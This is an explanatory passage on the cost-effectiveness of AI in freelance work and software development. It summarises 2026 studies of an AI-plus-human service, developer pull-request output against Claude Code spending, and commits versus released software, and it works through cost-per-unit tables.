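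One study compares actual prices, though the seller of the AI service ran it. *Tendem* (2026) tests a service that combines AI with human experts against freelancers on Upwork. Raters who didn't know who had produced the work scored Tendem's results higher, and the median job took 16.5 hours instead of 35. Tendem's median price was also lower, at $32 against $50, but its mean price was higher, at $69.20 against $48, because a few jobs needed a lot of human attention. A client buying many such jobs would therefore pay more in total with Tendem. These prices cover AI and people together, so they don't show what AI would cost by itself.

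### Software developers

Software companies seldom give a whole job to an agent, so they need to know whether a developer with AI tools produces enough extra work to cover their cost. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company set no limit on token use.

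Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase could have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave an average increase of only about 14% to 18%, with wide uncertainty, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

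Spending grew much faster than output, but from a very small base. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the average developer's Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 a month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. If a developer costs $200,000 a year, or about $16,700 a month, then $856 is about 5% of the monthly cost.

| Assumed effect of AI on output | Pull requests per month | Pay and tokens per pull request |
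|---|---|---|
| No AI, early 2025 | 21.2 | $786 |
| 14% more | 24.2 | $725 |
| 46% more (main estimate) | 31.0 | $566 |
| All of the observed increase | 44.3 | $396 |

The cost falls in every case. The calculation divides each developer's whole salary by their output, so it includes time spent reviewing AI's code as well as writing their own. A gain of only about 5% would cover the cost of the tokens. In code repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain was 12% but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the tools may not pay for themselves everywhere.

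The work the company was paying for also changed. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterward, and the typical pull request got bigger, so they weren't simply splitting their work to meet the target. But less human review could lead to problems that take longer to appear. He and colleagues consider the company unusually favorable for AI and treat their results as closer to an upper limit than an industry average.

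A pull request is only a step toward software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to the code). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install.

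Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for that human effort, so even unlimited free code would increase the number of releases only up to a limit. They also found that the number of new apps had risen overall across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

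If the tools add 5% to the cost of a developer, as in the company that He and colleagues studied, the same spending looks very different at each stage:

| What counts as output | Increase with AI | Change in cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 180% | −62% |
| Projects | 50% | −30% |
| Releases | 30% | −19% |
| Use of new apps | 0% | +5% |

The last row combines different groups, because the marketplace figures cover all new apps, not just those by the developers in the study. It also concerns apps for the public, and much business software never reaches an app store. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users need more time to find them. If the apps are poor, companies have paid slightly more for the same result, but if users just need more time, the cost per use will fall later even if token prices stay the same.
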